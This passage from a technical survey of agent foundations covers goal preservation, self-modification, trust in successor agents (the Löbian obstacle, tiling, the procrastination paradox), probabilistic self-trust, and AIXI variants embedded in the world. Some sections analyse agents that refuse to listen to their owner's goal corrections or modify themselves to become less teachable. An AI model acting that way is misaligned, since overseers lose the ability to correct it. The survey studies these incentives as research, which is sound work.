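Mistakes in the agent's knowledge do not grow in this way. If a perfect maximiser has a utility function that is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most $2 \times 0.01/(1-0.9) = 0.2$, however long it runs. An error of 0.01 in the probabilities of the next percept causes a loss of at most about 1.65. The agent still chooses what is best by its slightly mistaken standards, so it never selects a successor that is worse by those standards.

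These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this badly. The agent has lost only 0.01 when measured with its own discounting, but the people who depend on it at step 67 lose more. If they chose the discount factor only to make planning easier, discounting hides a loss that matters to them.

### When to accept a new goal

In most cases where an agent should accept a new goal, the change serves its present goal. Besides deterrence and promises, Bostrom mentions an agent that wants to become compassionate and an agent that changes its goals because other people have preferences about them. An agent may also delete part of its utility function to save space. If a clause has a one in 10,000 chance of changing utility by 1, but storing it lowers utility by 0.001, the agent does better without it.

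Omohundro gives the strange example of an agent whose utility is the total time for which its stored utility function has the value zero. The agent can best satisfy this goal by overwriting the stored function with zero.

Becoming a parent is harder to classify. Bostrom describes people who are not especially fond of children but decide to have one, expecting to love it once it arrives. They may already want to become someone who loves a child, in which case the change serves their present goals. They may also be willing to give weight to their later values simply because they will hold them.

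If an agent's goals are conditional on their own persistence, it cares about them only while it holds them, and it defers to its later goals when judging the future after they change. The designer of such an agent would have to specify which later goals deserve this deference. If all of them did, the agent would be hedonistic and would choose a utility function that always returns 1.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals as a means of achieving them. They accept that abandoning a goal usually makes an agent less likely to achieve it. But they argue that the agent is at no point irrational, because once it has abandoned the goal, it is no longer failing to pursue a goal it has.

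In Everitt and colleagues' model, however, the agent uses its current utility function to choose its next one. For the chess player, changing utility functions is worth 1 and another option is worth 6, so a realistic agent will not make the change. Southan and colleagues could reply that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to be realistic. This seems right, since hedonistic and ignorant agents are also possible. Goal preservation therefore depends on what kind of planner the agent is, and does not follow from intelligence alone.

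Designers may want an agent to keep learning what its goal should be, but a realistic agent may resist this. Suppose the guard robot's utility function now counts only the person's safety, but tomorrow its owner will tell it whether to protect the person or a painting. There is an 80% chance the owner will name the person, and the robot can protect only one of them. The robot's present utility function gives listening a value of 0.8 and refusing a value of 1, so the robot refuses to listen.

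The result is different if the robot has a single utility function that gives 1 for protecting whatever the owner names. Listening is then worth 1, and refusing is worth 0.8 because the robot would have to guess. Dewey's utility function works this way, keeping the uncertainty about the goal inside one fixed function. New evidence then changes the robot's beliefs about what it should protect, and the robot has no reason to resist.

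### Changes that damage the ability to learn

An agent that wants to learn can still damage its ability to do so. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study a learner that can edit its own methods, including the set of patterns it can represent. It accepts an edit when it can prove that the edit will immediately raise its utility, as measured on its limited data. Their "utility-learning tension" is the conflict between these immediate gains and what the learner needs to generalise.

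In their example, the learner sorts points on a line into two classes according to the sign of a polynomial, and it can raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this increases its utility. A polynomial of degree $d$ can reproduce any labelling of $d+1$ different points. With degree 19, the learner can fit 20 examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify the next point correctly.

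Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if the set of all rules it could reach through its edits has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough, whatever process generates the data. The VC dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way.

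Under one proposal, a learner accepts an edit only if it reduces errors on separate validation data by a set margin and the new rules belong to a collection that the designer fixed in advance, with a cap on its VC dimension. With high probability, each accepted edit then reduces the true error rate by at least $\tau$. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best achievable rate is 10% and $\tau$ is 2 percentage points, the learner can accept at most ten edits.

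But the learner must not be able to weaken these conditions. Wang and colleagues suggest protecting them externally or requiring every change to them to respect the same cap. They acknowledge that whatever protects the conditions would itself need protection.

Their learner considers only the immediate gain, so their result does not contradict Everitt and colleagues' theorem. A realistic agent would also count the errors that the edit would cause later, if it could predict them. Learning can still be possible without the guarantee. AIXI, for example, considers an unlimited range of environments and can still learn to predict because it favours simple ones. But the amount of data it needs depends on how complex the true environment is, so no fixed amount is enough for every environment.

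In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) apply the argument to human correction. They call an agent "teachable" if it can still absorb corrections after modifying itself. It might lose this ability by discarding concepts that its present task doesn't need, or by giving less and less weight to human feedback. Engineers could then keep sending corrections, and the agent could keep processing them, with little effect on its behavior. If corrections tend to lower the agent's expected utility, it has an incentive to modify itself in this way.

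The evidence for this is still thin. A small classification experiment compared a learner that stopped training at a set limit with one that trained for longer. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between test loss and training loss was 0.030 for the first and 0.058 for the second. The same corrective training then improved accuracy on new examples by 0.50 percentage points for the first learner and 0.44 for the second. The 0.06-point difference is much smaller than the spread of each learner's results, which was 0.3 to 0.4 points. The researchers also set the length of training themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent would choose to become less teachable.

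Wang and colleagues recommend testing an agent by giving it a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes. They also suggest reserving some of its capacity for future corrections, so that ordinary training cannot use it up. A realistic agent with a fixed goal might see this reserve as wasted capacity, or as a way for others to change its goal. An agent that is uncertain about its goal, like the robot waiting to hear what it should protect, has its own reason to keep the reserve if it expects the corrections to be informative.

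## Trusting a successor whose actions cannot be predicted

A realistic agent judges a new policy by predicting what that policy will do, but it can't do this for a successor more capable than itself. Suppose the guard robot's owner offers to replace it with a newer model that is much better at anticipating attacks. If the old robot could work out how the new one would respond to every attack, it could respond the same way itself, and the new robot would offer little beyond better hardware. The old robot therefore has to decide whether to hand over the job without knowing what the new one will do.

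Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict minds smarter than our own. Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent should be able to trust its future self to pursue its goals intelligently without knowing exactly what it will do. People often do this, as when they plan the route to a new city without planning every turn of the steering wheel.

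Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they had good reason to believe it would try to win because they understood how it searched through possible games. In formal work, this becomes a rule that an agent may refer to its successor's actions only inside quantifiers such as "for every action". The old robot can't establish that the new one will block the left door, but it may be able to establish that every action the new one takes will have passed a certain check.

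Standard decision theory cannot represent this kind of reasoning because it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Under that assumption, an agent that knew its successor's code would also know its successor's actions.

### What the old robot has to establish

Demski and Garrabrant call the wider problem robust delegation. They compare it to royal succession and to keeping an organisation true to its purpose over time. They also argue that an embedded agent faces the same problem just by continuing to exist, because its future self is another part of the world.

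The old robot's plan can fail because the new robot has the wrong goal or because it pursues the right goal badly. Before the owner scraps it, the old robot needs good grounds for believing that neither will happen, since it can't check on the new robot afterward.

Passing on the goal is difficult if the old robot can't write it down exactly. Optimisation amplifies small differences between a stated goal and the intended one, so the same mistake may do more damage when the successor is more capable. Demski and Garrabrant compare the successor to someone trying to help a toddler, whose wishes may not make sense and may depend on how one asks.

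One remedy is a "quantilizer", which picks at random from the best fraction $f$ of a set of actions that its designer trusts on average. If the designer overestimates the actions in the whole set by at most $c$ on average, it overestimates the selected actions by at most $c/f$ on average. With $c = 0.01$, choosing from the best 10% limits the average overestimate to 0.1, while choosing from the best 1% allows it to reach 1. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to build another quantilizer, so this protection may last only one generation.

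Tests can reveal a lot about a successor's competence, but they may not measure the right kind. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code and found a mismatch between an agent's score on programming tests and its potential for further self-improvement. If the new guard robot will later choose its own replacement, the old robot needs to know how well the new one will choose, as well as how well it guards.

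Trusting a successor doesn't always require certainty. Suppose the person will live eight more years if the owner keeps the old robot, nine if the new robot is sound and two if it is flawed. If $p$ is the probability that the new robot is sound, replacing the old one gives the person an expected $9p + 2(1-p)$ years, which is more than 8 when $p$ is above about 86%. Good test results might justify that much confidence.

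If each replacement in a long series has an independent 1% chance of introducing a fatal flaw, the chance of getting through 100 of them is only about 37%. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, makes this argument for using mathematical proof. If the axioms of a proof system are true, everything it proves is true, so the risk does not grow with each step. The argument applies best to changes in a program running on a reliable chip, since the outside world is much harder to describe with axioms.

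### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward way to build such an agent fails.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analyze the failure using an agent that has a safe default action for every situation. A separate, untrusted program suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a proof, in some formal system $T$, that the suggested action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's.

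Suppose the program suggests installing a successor that works the same way and uses the same system $T$. The agent already knows that the successor's default actions would be good enough. It then tries to reason as follows:

1. In any situation, the successor will either take its default action or take an action that $T$ proves to be at least as good.
2. If it takes the default, the result is good enough.
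3. If it takes an action that $T$ proves to be at least as good, that action really is at least as good.
4. The successor is therefore good enough in every situation.

The difficulty is in step 3. If the agent had the successor's proof, it could check each line and accept the conclusion. But the successor won't write the proof until later, and the agent does not know which action it will be about. The agent therefore needs a general principle that whatever $T$ proves about such actions is true. If $\Box P$ means "$T$ proves $P$", this principle is $\Box P \to P$.

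Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that if $T$ proves $\Box P \to P$, then $T$ already proves $P$:

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

So $T$ can vouch for its own proofs of a statement only if it can prove that statement anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

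1. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box P \to P$. Add the assumption that $P$ is false, and call the stronger system $T'$.
2. $T'$ proves that $T$ does not prove $P$, because otherwise $P$ would be true.
3. If $T'$ contained a contradiction, $T$ could prove $P$ by contradiction. By showing that $T$ does not prove $P$, $T'$ therefore proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, $T'$ is inconsistent, so $T$ proves $P$.

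If the agent adds the principle for every statement of the form "this action is at least as good as the default", $T$ will prove all of them, including those about terrible actions. Without the principle, the agent can't approve the successor. An agent that relies on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't use this argument to justify even an obviously safe rewrite of itself.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle found in mathematical proof also affects standard logics of knowledge and belief once they can express statements about themselves. It arises if an agent believes what follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes every theorem of its logic. The paper proposes weaker logics that avoid the problem.

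### A chain that runs out

The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the principle that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, because $T_7$ includes this principle for $T_6$, though not for $T_7$ itself. Mathematicians have good reason to think that all these systems are consistent, although proving it takes a somewhat stronger assumption than ZFC.

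But each successor has to use a weaker system than its predecessor. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, an agent that starts with $T_7$ can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches $T_0$, the weakest system in the chain. If the guard robot's owner replaced it every year, then after seven years the current robot could not approve another replacement. Starting with $T_{100}$ would only delay this, and each new robot would still be able to prove less than the last, even though the replacements were meant to be more capable.

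*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. The first agent then only has to judge whether a particular conclusion justifies a particular action, rather than trust in advance everything the successor might prove. A self-modifying machine could similarly allow changes to only some parts of its code. The approach may work when the successor is an adviser, but not when the first agent is a robot about to be scrapped that must leave the decisions to its successor.

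### The procrastination paradox

Letting an agent trust its successor without a proof that the trust is justified can go wrong even if it does not lead to a contradiction, as the procrastination paradox shows.

Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button, which is worth 1, or leave it to a successor with the same code in the same situation. Pressing is the default, so the agent waits only if it can show that waiting is just as good. It reasons as follows:

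1. If the agent waits, its successor will either press the button or find an argument that someone will press it later.
2. The successor's arguments are trustworthy.
3. Either way, someone will press the button, so waiting is also worth 1.

The agent waits. Its successor is in the same position and also waits, as does every later successor, so nobody ever presses the button. Each agent falsely believes that someone will press it, but none ever reaches a step at which it could discover this.

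An agent that uses ZFC can't take step 2, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the paradox. A good theory of trust has to let the agent approve sound successors without letting it put off the job forever.

*reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that the paradox also affects agents that use a form of probabilistic self-reference instead of proofs. In the discussion, one commenter traces the mistake to a chain of reasoning with no starting point. If there can be only finitely many successors, the last one must press the button because nobody is left to do it later. Another commenter doubts that the paradox matters, since infinite chains seem unlikely in real life. The reply is that people immediately see that someone has to press the button, even in the infinite case, so a theory without this conclusion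 has not captured how people reason.

Small changes to the example also remove the paradox. If the agent thinks that waiting carries even a 1% chance that nobody will ever press the button, for example because something may destroy the whole line of successors first, waiting is worth at most 0.99, so it presses now. Discounting also gives it a reason to press now. If each step after the press is worth 1, discounted by a factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ per step, pressing now is worth 10 and waiting one step is worth at most 9. But discounting is a choice about what matters. One question in the discussion of reflective oracles is whether a wonderful civilisation that lasted for some finite time and then died could be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. Someone who thinks it could not should not want an agent to discount the civilisation's future.

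### Keeping the same proof system

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper includes a partial solution by Benja Fallenstein, called parametric polymorphism, in which all the agents use the same proof system. The system contains a symbol $\kappa$ for a whole number that it leaves unspecified, and it has the principle

$$\kappa > 0 \;\to\; \bigl(\Box\varphi(\kappa) \to \varphi(\kappa-1)\bigr).$$

If the system proves a statement about $\kappa$, and $\kappa$ is above 0, the agent may conclude that the statement is true of $\kappa - 1$. This principle is safe because it does not apply when $\kappa$ is 0, so everything the system proves is true for that value. When $\kappa$ is 1, the principle relies only on what is true at 0, so it is true there too, and the same reasoning extends to each higher value in turn.

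Suppose the guard robot tries to prove that nobody in its line of successors will harm the person for the next $\kappa$ steps. If $\kappa$ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the robot checks that its own next step is safe. Its successor will act only on a proof that the following $\kappa$ steps are safe, from which the robot may conclude that $\kappa-1$ of them are. Adding its own step gives $\kappa$ safe steps. The successor can use the same argument, and the line of successors can continue indefinitely because no robot knows how large $\kappa$ is.

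The argument works for goals of avoiding something at every step, but not for goals of eventually achieving something. "Someone will press the button within $\kappa$ steps" is false when $\kappa$ is 0 and nobody has pressed it yet, so the chain of reasoning can't start. The same limitation also blocks the procrastination paradox. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* calls the two endless chains in the 2013 work "clever" but says they have a "nonstandard flavor".

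Fallenstein and Soares describe another endless sequence of systems, in which each system can trust the *next* one. All of them prove only true statements, but the trust covers only claims that something holds at every time $\ell$, where a computation can check each time separately. An example is the claim that, for every time $\ell$, the robot has not harmed the person by time $\ell$.

They show that comparisons of discounted utility can also take this form. The agent has to prove that, for any two finite horizons, what a new action earns by the first horizon, plus the most it could earn afterwards, is at least what the default earns by the second. If the new action is worse, this inequality fails for some pair of horizons. In the button example, an agent that waits one step can't get more than 9, and the total from pressing at once passes 9 after 22 steps. An agent can therefore approve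 an unlimited series of rewrites, but it has to accept a discounted goal.

### Trust with probabilities

Real agents seldom have proofs about the world, so it would be useful for them to reason with probabilities instead. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can give high probability to whatever it will later believe without having to believe everything now.

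The same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed a way for an agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Their reflection principle says that if the agent's probability for a statement is strictly between $a$ and $b$, the agent is certain that this probability is between $a$ and $b$. The agent can therefore know its own probabilities to any precision, but not always exactly.

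The agent avoids a contradiction because it does not know its own probabilities exactly. Consider a sentence $G$ that means "the agent's probability for $G$ is below 0.5". If the probability were below 0.5, the agent would be certain of this and would give $G$ probability 1. If it were above 0.5, the agent would be certain of that and would give $G$ probability 0. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.5, and the agent cannot tell whether the true figure is slightly lower.

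This approach has two major drawbacks. Demski and colleagues note that it is computationally infeasible. Fallenstein and Soares add that it is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems, so replacing proofs with probabilities does not by itself make trust safe.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, is computable, at least in principle. It treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market where efficient trading programs bet on mathematical statements, and no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This gives the agent a form of self-trust. If it supposes that it will later assign a statement a probability above 90%, then under that supposition it already assigns the statement a probability of at least about 90%. The agent can therefore rely on a future self that has done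 more thinking, without knowing what that self will conclude.

Logical induction's guarantees apply in the long run, and Demski and colleagues warn that the agent's early beliefs can be almost anything. A guard robot that has to choose its replacement tonight can't rely on these guarantees. Logical induction is also a theory of belief, so it doesn't determine how the agent should act. Adding a satisfactory decision rule has proved difficult, partly because a full description of the agent's beliefs is much larger than any statement it has beliefs about.

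### Tiling theorems since 2025

Demski and colleagues use a broader definition of tiling. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance, and a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them trusts its later selves to keep them. *Seeking Collaborators* argues that this test is demanding and that most existing decision theories fail it.

*Understanding Trust* applies the test to updateless decision theory, under which an agent should take the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its success depends only on its outward behavior. But the proof has little bearing on trust, because the agent has already worked out every future action.

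A more realistic agent makes each decision when it comes up, and may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it will choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, red has an expected value of $4 and green $2, so it chooses red. It would do better to install a rule that picks green both times, so it has a reason to modify itself.

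The main theorem assumes that the agent has no such coordination problems. Roughly, the proof compares a modification that forces a particular later action with leaving the later decision open:

1. Forcing the action is worth the same as leaving the agent unmodified and supposing that it will take that action anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best later action the agent could name now.
3. The agent expects at least as much from whatever action its decision rule will select as from the best one it could name.
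4. It knows that its future self will follow the rule, so it has no reason to force anything.

This is Vingean because the agent needs to know only the rule, not what the rule will select. Step 3 is the weak point. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They also admit that the restrictions on self-modification are severe, since each modification can change only one later decision and can't force another modification. Some limits are probably unavoidable, because an agent can't learn from experience how well a permanent change will turn out in the end.

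*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes step 3 by letting the agent undervalue its future decisions by up to $\varepsilon$. The error carries through the proof without growing, so the agent never prefers a modification by more than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the agent may still make a change from which it expects to gain 0.04. To rule out such changes in the long run, the error has to shrink to zero for all available modifications together as the agent learns.

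In continuing work on proof-based agents, a post in the feed *LessWrong (30+ Karma)* suggests that an agent can get basic tiling by proving that there will be safety proofs in the future, without trying to prove safety directly. This avoids step 3 of the original argument, where the agent had to infer that an action was good from the fact that its successor could prove it. But anyone who wants to know that the successor is safe still has to make that inference, so they have to trust the proof system from outside.

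*Understanding Trust* assumes in its theorems that the agent and its later selves have the same utility function and starting beliefs. The guard robot can't assume this about a newer model from a different factory. Before relying on any such theorem, it would have to find out what the new robot's goal is, whether its beliefs about the world are reasonable, and whether it runs the decision rule its makers describe.

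## Theories that place the agent inside the world it models

The guard robot can foresee its own destruction or replacement only if its model of the world includes the robot. AIXI's method of considering every possible program doesn't extend easily to this case. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) shows how the method fails when the agent has limited computing power. Suppose the agent predicts its next percept by running every short program that needs at most a million steps per turn. Running them all takes more than a million steps per turn, so simulating any world that contains the agent does too, and the agent gives every such world probability zero.

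Several theories try to include the agent in its own model of the world. Some include only its actions, others its code, and the most ambitious also include the physical process that runs the code. When a plan extends past the agent's death or modification, it matters whether the agent can represent that event and whether its goal can rank the outcomes that follow.

### AIXI variants that predict their own actions

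AIXI predicts its percepts but treats its actions as free choices. To predict its actions as well, it would need a hypothesis that describes AIXI itself. It has none, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of the worlds it considers.

Reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute constructed in 2015, removes this mismatch with a "reflective oracle". The oracle answers queries about the probable output of any program, including programs that use the same oracle. A program could query the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite, but the oracle avoids a contradiction by answering such queries at random. Reflective AIXI and all its hypotheses can use the oracle, so one of those hypotheses can be a world that contains reflective AIXI.

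Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective oracles an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because an ordinary program can approximate one such oracle in the limit. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

Self-AIXI, from 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. Like the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe, it optimises only its next action and relies on predictions of its later actions. If a robot has learned that it guards the door carelessly after every software update, it can take that into account when deciding whether to allow another update. However, Self-AIXI assumes at the start that its policy and its environment are independent, so it can't treat its own actions as evidence about the world.

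### Joint AIXI and the copying environment

Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI drops this assumption. Its hypotheses $\nu_i$ are programs that generate the whole history, actions and percepts alike, and it averages them with weights $w_i$:

$$\xi(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t).$$

The agent predicts the next percept by dividing the probability of the history that includes this percept by the probability of the history up to the latest action. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under these predictions.

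Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose a robot assigns probability 0.5 to attackers being nearby, and expects to raise the alarm with probability 0.9 if they are and 0.1 if they are not. If the robot uses joint AIXI, its probability that attackers are nearby rises to 0.9 when it considers raising the alarm. If it uses ordinary AIXI, the probability stays at 0.5. Joint AIXI might therefore keep quiet because raising the alarm would be evidence of attackers. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning evidential decision theory.

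Joint AIXI can also fail to learn a very simple world. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, each action is 0 or 1, and the percept is a reward equal to the action. Ordinary AIXI learns this world, in the sense that the probability it gives to the entire run of correct percepts never falls below some fixed positive number. But for certain sequences of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct run falls to 0, because it repeatedly gives the next correct percept a probability noticeably below 1, and these probabilities multiply. If it gave a probability of 0.9 fifty times, the probability of the whole run would be at most about 0.005.

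These sequences are uncomputable, and the proof assumes that an adversary chooses them. In practice, joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter therefore leave open whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments.

Wyeth and Hutter also show that normalisation repairs part of the problem. It divides the probability of each possible percept by their total, so that the probabilities sum to 1. If joint AIXI gives 0.7 to the correct percept and 0.01 to the wrong one, with 0.29 missing, the normalised probability of the correct one is $0.7/0.71$, or about 0.99. After normalisation, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment whose percepts never stop, even if an adversary chooses the actions. They think this result is unlikely to extend to environments with random percepts, but the question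 is open.

Normalisation works because the probability of the wrong percept eventually becomes negligible compared with that of the correct one. Without normalisation, joint AIXI's remaining doubt must therefore be almost entirely semimeasure loss. If we interpret this loss as the probability of death, joint AIXI keeps expecting its percepts to end in a world where they never do. Normalisation removes this false expectation, but it also removes the agent's ability to represent a real end to its percepts. The agent would then have to represent death as an endless blank percept.

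Wyeth and Hutter briefly mention a variant that may avoid this trade-off. It weights each hypothesis by how well the hypothesis has predicted percepts and ignores how well it has predicted actions. The variant gives any sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ordinary AIXI does, so it does not fail in the copying environment.

### Predicting a whole universe

Meulemans and colleagues combine joint prediction with reflective oracles. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a universe that contains the agent. The true universe can be one of these hypotheses, so the agent's predictions converge to the truth.

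The agent's preference for simple hypotheses leads it to expect other agents to resemble it, because one program that describes two similar agents is shorter than two separate programs. If it plays a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. Similarly, a robot could treat its own decision to shield someone as evidence that identical robots will shield people after it is gone.

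This reasoning might also help with the anvil problem. If a robot sees an anvil crush an identical robot, the hypothesis that the same thing could happen to it is fairly short. But the similarity theorem is about how agents behave, so it does not guarantee that the robot will reach the right conclusion about its hardware.

All of these variants keep the same goal, a perception-based reward. The robot may correctly predict that its copies will save people next year but have no reason to care.

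### An agent that the world computes

Orseau and Ring go further and make the agent part of the world's computation, in two stages. In the first, the agent's code and memory are in the world, but a separate, infinitely powerful computer runs the code. At each step the agent proposes its next policy, and the world determines which policy it gets. The agent can then predict, for example, that engineers will give it new sensors or more efficient code.

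When rewards can depend on an agent's code, no reward-maximising agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives it reward 0 and gives every other agent reward 1.

In the second stage, the world also runs the code. Soares's "Heating Up game" shows why this matters. An agent can take one prize from a box, or do a very long calculation that lets it open the box and take all ten. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot. The outcome therefore depends on how much the agent computes as well as which action it chooses, and a model that puts the agent's computer outside the world omits the heat that computing produces.

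Let $x_t$ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step $t$, written as a string of bits. The first string, $x_1$, is the program that the designers install. Orseau and Ring define its value as expected utility:

$$V(x_1\ldots x_{t-1}) = \sum_{x_t} \rho(x_t \mid x_1\ldots x_{t-1})\,\bigl[\,\gamma_t\,u(x_1\ldots x_t) + V(x_1\ldots x_t)\,\bigr].$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability of each way the world might change the bits, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to 1. The most intelligent agent of length $l$ or less is the initial program with the highest value:

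$$x_1^* = \arg\max_{|x_1|\,\le\, l} V(x_1).$$

The limit applies only at the start, and the agent may grow later if the world allows it.

This formula contains no separate actions or percepts, and it maximises nothing after the first step. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers who choose $x_1$ make a genuine choice, and add that the programmers are also part of the world.

Death requires no special rule here. If an explosion destroys the robot, the next string describes the wreckage, and the sum continues. Orseau and Ring also allow the later strings to cover the entire environment, even though the initial program is short, so the utility function can depend on things that were never part of the agent.

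For an agent in the Game of Life, one possible utility function gives 1 for each step in which a pattern called the agent's "heart" survives, so the agent has to avoid patterns that would destroy it. Another counts the live cells in the whole grid, so its value still depends on what happens after the heart is gone.

Suppose the guard robot's designers can install a program that shields the person or one that stays back. As before, the person has a 90% chance of surviving for ten years with shielding and a 20% chance without it, and shielding destroys the robot at once. If each year has weight $1/10$ and the utility is 1 while the person is alive, the shielding program is worth 0.9 and the other is worth 0.2. If the utility is instead 1 while the robot's heart is intact, the shielding program is worth 0 and the other is worth 1.

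The measure can therefore rank what happens after the agent's end, but the agent may have no concept of that end. Orseau and Ring point out that the best program need not represent the utility function at all. In this example, a reflex to step in front of people would be enough.

Wyeth and Hutter agree that the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. Soares points out that the formula takes $\rho$ as given, so the designer must already have beliefs about how the world would treat every possible program. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard similarly objects that the framework assumes nothing about what the agent observes, so it does not explain how to learn $\rho$. Orseau and Ring themselves admit that they "greatly lack insight into" $\rho$.

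These objections seem right if the aim is to explain how an agent learns about its world. The formula works well as a definition of what a designer wants from a mortal agent, but someone still has to find out that shielding succeeds 90% of the time.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) is an attempt to describe an agent that forms beliefs about the world as a whole and then finds itself in it. Filan discusses the theory with Kosoy in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

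Kosoy starts from the premise that physics does not directly predict what a camera will record. A dualistic agent therefore needs a "bridge rule" that translates particles and fields into percepts, and this rule may be far more complicated than the physics.

Her example is an agent whose camera someone covers with a towel. The agent might suspect that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black. For a dualistic agent, "every pixel is black" is a short description, so the hypothesis is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics. In physical terms, however, a camera is a complicated object with no special importance, and a law that mentioned it would be extremely long. When planning for events after its death, a dualistic agent may therefore find it quite plausible that everything changes once its camera goes dark for good, while a physicalist agent has a strong reason to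 expect the world to continue as before.

A hypothesis in this theory covers physical states and the outputs of computations together. The two are connected; for example, the number on a calculator's screen depends on what 7 × 9 is. The agent does not know every output in advance, so it considers several possible outputs for each program.

Each of the agent's hypotheses is also a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, like the credal sets in Wyeth and Hutter's work on missing probability. The theory uses losses instead of utilities, so the agent prepares for the worst distribution by choosing the policy whose greatest expected loss is smallest.

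### Which computations the world runs

The "bridge transform" takes such a hypothesis and determines which programs the world is running. Kosoy explains to Filan that a program counts as running if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different.

In a simple example, the world contains one lamp, and the agent does not know whether a program outputs 0 or 1. If the lamp would certainly be on for output 1 and off for output 0, the world must be running the program, because the lamp depends on the result. If the lamp has a 50% chance of being on in either case, nothing visible depends on the result, and the program may not be running.

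Now suppose the lamp is connected to an unreliable computer. With probability 0.7, the computer runs the program and the lamp shows the output. Otherwise, the lamp comes on at random half the time. It is then on with probability 0.85 if the output is 1 and 0.15 if the output is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.15 for "on" and 0.15 for "off", so the greatest possible probability that the program is not running is 0.3. In general, if $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the probabilities of each physical state $x$ under the two outputs, it is

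$$\sum_x \min\bigl(P_0(x),\,P_1(x)\bigr).$$

The agent finds itself in the world by checking whether the world would be different if its own source code produced a different output. Kosoy's example is an agent that wonders whether it will see a red room. It compares what would happen if its program responded to a red room by raising its left hand or its right. If the world would differ between the two cases, the world runs the program with a red room as input, so the agent sees one.

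This also defines the agent's death as the point after which nothing in the world depends on what its program would do with any further percept. The world continues after the agent ends, unlike in an AIXI hypothesis that simply stops.

If someone shuts the robot down temporarily and restarts it with its record intact, its sequence of percepts and actions continues where it left off. For the same reason, Kosoy says, sleep and anaesthesia need not interrupt an agent's history. But if someone runs the robot's program with invented memories, the agent does not treat the resulting behaviour as its own choice. Kosoy added this rule because an agent that treated such behaviour as its own could not trust its memory enough to learn.

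### A goal about computations

The loss function depends on which programs the world runs and what they output. A selfish agent's loss depends on whether the world runs the agent's program with pleasant inputs. An unselfish agent's loss can depend on programs that represent other people or a whole society.

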